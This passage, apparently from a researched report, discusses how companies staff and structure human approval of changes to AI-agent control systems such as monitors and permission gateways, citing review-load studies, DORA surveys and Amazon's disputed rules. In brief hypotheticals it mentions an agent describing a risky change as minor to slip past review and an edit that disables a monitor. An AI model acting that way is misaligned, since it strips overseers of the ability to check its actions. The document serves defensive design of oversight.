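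This is why approvers' time can become the bottleneck when agents write faster. A company that can approve 50 protected changes a week copes comfortably with 40, but its queue is no longer stable once 50 arrive each week. Hiring helps more than one might expect. At 48 arrivals a week, raising the capacity to 58 would cut the wait back to half a day. But if the number of changes keeps growing, the company has to keep hiring.

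Moving half the changes out of the protected set would cut arrivals from 48 to 24 and the wait from two and a half days to about an hour and a half. The saving would be smaller if the company mostly removed changes that are quick to review. The company also can't simply pick the half that causes the most complaints, because some of those changes may not be safe to remove.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

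The best evidence on what happens to reviewers comes from ordinary code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

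| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes as before without writing anything. A silent approval doesn't show what the reviewer checked, though the review may still have been careful.

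Pull requests that received a review with comments also took longer to merge. Before the volume grew, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, although a much smaller share of the work now went through such a review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human reviewers rather than by getting them to review faster.

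In the study by He and colleagues, careful human review fell by almost half, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and pull request authors did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after their AI-written changes. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures are even less informative about safety controls, since a change that makes a monitor let everything through gives engineers no reason to reverse it.

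The study covers one company, which placed no limit on its developers' spending on AI tools, and nobody assigned the tools at random. Under its main model, AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5-fold in output per developer, less than the observed doubling. The cause makes little difference to the reviewers, who have to deal with the whole increase.

At the same growth rates, the example company would receive 124 protected changes a week instead of 40, and its approvers could handle 75 instead of 50. The backlog would then grow by 49 changes every week. If the company moved half the changes out of the protected set, 62 would arrive each week and the average wait would be about three hours. This is closer to a stress test than a forecast, because changes to controls may well grow more slowly than code in general.

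The company in the study could let a third of its pull requests skip human review. A control pipeline exists to prevent that, so when reviewers are overloaded, either changes wait longer or approvers read less carefully. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to monitor which code people have stopped reading. A protected set is one way to make that decision, because it names the changes that may not skip review.

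### What surveys found about outside approval

*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), written well before coding agents existed, reports that approval by an external body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. The book describes external approval as worse than having no approval process at all, and recommends review by a colleague combined with automated checks that reject bad changes.

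DORA, a research programme at Google, similarly found in its annual survey, *Accelerate* (2019), that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. More approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases, which are riskier because more can go wrong at once.

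These findings seriously challenge the case for separate pipelines. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* counts approval by anyone outside the team proposing the change as part of the traditional heavyweight process. That includes approval by the control team, which is outside the service team. DORA accepts that someone other than the author should approve a change but would let a close colleague do it, as happened in the opening example with the edit that disabled the monitor.

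It is also uncertain how far the findings carry over. They are correlations from surveys, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Companies with more failures would then have more approvals, which could hide a benefit of approvals. DORA classes companies as "low performers" partly because they release slowly, so it is unsurprising that many of them have slow approvals. The surveys also count only failures that somebody noticed.

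The finding about speed is better supported than the finding about safety. A control team may cause the same delays as boards do, even if its members can read code. A clear process seems to help, since respondents who knew how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in DORA's top group. For a control pipeline, that might mean publishing the list of protected files, the current wait time and the tests a change has to pass.

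DORA's more recent work mostly concerns AI's wider effects. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that greater use of AI was associated with a definite but not huge improvement. Neither finding comes from a test of outside approval, but if AI does amplify existing problems, a company whose approvals are already slow should expect agents to make the delay worse.

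### Amazon's disputed extra reviews

Amazon may have added approvals after outages on its retail site in March 2026, although it disputes much of the reporting. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages* relays a Business Insider report, based on internal documents, that the company introduced temporary rules for about 335 critical systems, requiring engineers to get two people to review each change and to record it in an approval tool. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's account of a note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

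Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved such a tool, which gave an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and none involved AI-written code. Both accounts could be true if the extra reviews applied to every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But this is only a guess, because Amazon's statement did not mention the 90-day rules.

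The case is therefore poor evidence that companies are adding sign-off because of AI, and no evidence that sign-off works. It is still relevant to exceptions, because NDTV reports that the 5 March outage, in which Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, followed a change that somebody deployed without the formal approval process. If so, Amazon already had a suitable process, and the failure was that somebody could skip it.

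### When approval adds delay but no safety

Critics can reasonably say that a control team will end up as another approval board, which delays every change and catches few of the bad ones. The best reply is to stop treating every protected change alike. A company might sort them into tiers:

- A correction to the wording of an alert needs only automated tests.
- A new permission to read harmless data needs one approver.
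- A change to the monitor's code, or a permission to spend money, needs two.

A program should assign each change's tier based on its content, because an agent or a hurried engineer could describe a risky change as minor. The program's rules then belong in the protected set too.

Automated policy tests reduce the work within each tier. One test could reject any permission file that lets the agent issue refunds above $500. Another could use the planted calls from the company's staged rollouts. The approvers can then spend their 48 minutes on questions that no test covers.

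Some evidence supports automated tests. DORA recommends them along with peer review, and Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) found that the companies with the most effective change management emphasised automated testing and relied much less on manual approval. Puppet and CircleCI both sell automation software, however, and their survey covered ordinary releases. There is less evidence for risk tiers. In their study, He and colleagues recommend something similar, but they did not compare companies that sort changes in advance with companies that don't.

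### When a company is too small

A firm with five engineers can't set aside three of them as a control team. Its main difficulty is finding approvers who had nothing to do with the request, since everyone at such a firm works on everything. A requester and two approvers make up three of the five engineers, and somebody will often be on holiday. The hours are a smaller problem. If the firm makes three protected changes a week and two people each spend 48 minutes on every change, the reviews take less than five hours of staff time a week.

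The firm can rent its controls instead. A vendor would run the monitor and the gateway on its own servers, review changes to their code and keep them out of reach of the firm's agent. The firm would still have to set what its agent may do, but a founder could approve those settings from an account the agent can't use. The SEC lets brokers divide responsibility for their order checks in a similar way.

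Renting hosted controls spreads the cost of infrastructure and approvers over many customers, but one bad update can then reach all of them at once, as it did with CrowdStrike. If the vendor's own agents write the monitor, the customer also depends on the vendor having separated its pipelines properly. A small customer can ask about this but will rarely be able to check. The argument for hosted controls is sensible, but it is based on the broker rule and general reasoning, not on any comparison of firms that rent their controls with firms that run their own.

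Some small firms may do better to give the agent less power, so that it needs fewer controls and fewer people to approve changes to them. They would, however, give up some of the work the agent could have done.

### When a slow fix is the danger

Critics' objection to separate pipelines is strongest when the change waiting for approval is itself a safety fix. Suppose the monitor has stopped detecting one kind of dangerous command. If the repair waits two and a half days for a decision, the agent will make about 5,000 tool calls at the example company's rate with nothing to catch that command. A shared pipeline with a quick review might have released the repair the same afternoon.

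Approving tighter restrictions in advance removes part of this delay. Under the company's emergency rules, the engineer on duty can remove a permission on her own, so she could block the tool that runs the dangerous command while the new monitor code waits for the approvers' agreement. The agent can't do some useful work without that tool, but the danger ends within minutes.

The repair can go to the front of the approvers' queue. In the same queueing model, if two of the 48 weekly changes are urgent and the approvers take them as soon as they finish their current review, an urgent change gets a decision in about an hour and a half on average. The others wait 2.6 days instead of 2.5.

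The fast route works only while few changes count as urgent. If half did, urgent changes would still take a little over two hours, but the rest would wait nearly five days. Every team would then have a stronger reason to call its change urgent. The control team therefore has to decide what qualifies, and it should probably reserve the fast route for faults that leave an agent unchecked, rather than features that are late for a customer.

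Neither remedy appears to have been tested in a published trial with AI agents, so the case for them rests on the arithmetic and on the reasons for treating restrictions differently from permissions. A company can easily measure how long its own approvers take, but a short wait may only mean that they have stopped reading closely. It can also easily count approvals without a comment, as He and colleagues did. A sudden rise would be a reason to add approvers or reduce the protected set before the next urgent fix arrives.
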